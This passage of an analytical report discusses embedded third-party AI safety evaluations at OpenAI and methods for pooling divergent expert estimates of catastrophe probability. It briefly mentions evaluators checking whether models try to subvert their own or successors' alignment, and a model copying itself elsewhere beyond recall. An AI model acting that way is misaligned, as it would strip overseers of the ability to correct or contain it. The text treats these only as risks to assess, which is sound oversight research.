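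OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from what they publish and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

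Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Such disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give the findings, because a report of no subversion is much weaker evidence if the evaluators could examine only a small part of the system.

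Embedded evaluators deserve the most weight on what they were able to examine. Access to a company's records doesn't help anyone predict how governments will respond to an AI disaster, so it shouldn't add weight to an evaluator's estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe. An assessor also shouldn't count the company and its evaluator as independent sources when both rely on the same internal data. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop proposed that developers build the first risk model and outside evaluators challenge it with their own information. They added that an organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit that developer.

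### When the range matters more than the pooled figure

Sometimes an assessor doesn't need to pool at all. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, slightly less than a year of world output. The safeguard is worth its price if

probability × 10% × $100 trillion > cost

| Cost of the safeguard | Probability needed | Sceptics (0.12%) | Geometric mean (1.7%) | Average (10%) | Concerned (20%) |
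|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | buy | buy | buy | buy |
| $500 billion | 5% | don't buy | don't buy | buy | buy |
| $3 trillion | 30% | don't buy | don't buy | don't buy | don't buy |

At $10 billion or $3 trillion, both groups would make the same choice, so there is no point arguing about their weights. At $500 billion, the choice depends on the formula used to pool their estimates.

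Comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes can help with the $500 billion case. If the sceptics are right, buying the safeguard saves an expected $12 billion, a net loss of $488 billion. If the concerned group is right, refusing to buy it saves $500 billion but gives up an expected $2 trillion, a net loss of $1.5 trillion. Refusing is the costlier mistake by a factor of about three. This comparison always gives the same answer as averaging the two probabilities with equal weights, which is a good argument for using the average when making a decision.

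An assessor who distrusts any single probability can keep the whole range of estimates. *Opinion pooling* surveys this approach alongside the formulas. The assessor then needs a rule for which end of the range to act on. A regulator that wants the risk below 1% could require even the concerned group's estimate to be under that limit, which would block almost everything, or accept the sceptics' estimate, which would block almost nothing. A rough model may be enough for choosing between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order.

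Decisions can also be revised, some more easily than others. A company can end a pause after six weeks, but it may not be able to recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere. Even a reversible pause can do harm, especially if AI would have produced medical treatments sooner without it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend preparing for several possible futures and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a rethink, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, although models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the report's first draft.

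With triggers like these, the overall probability of catastrophe may matter less than whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk in July was low. If crossing the early-warning threshold had required Anthropic to slow down, their disagreement about that threshold would have mattered far more than their agreement about the risk.
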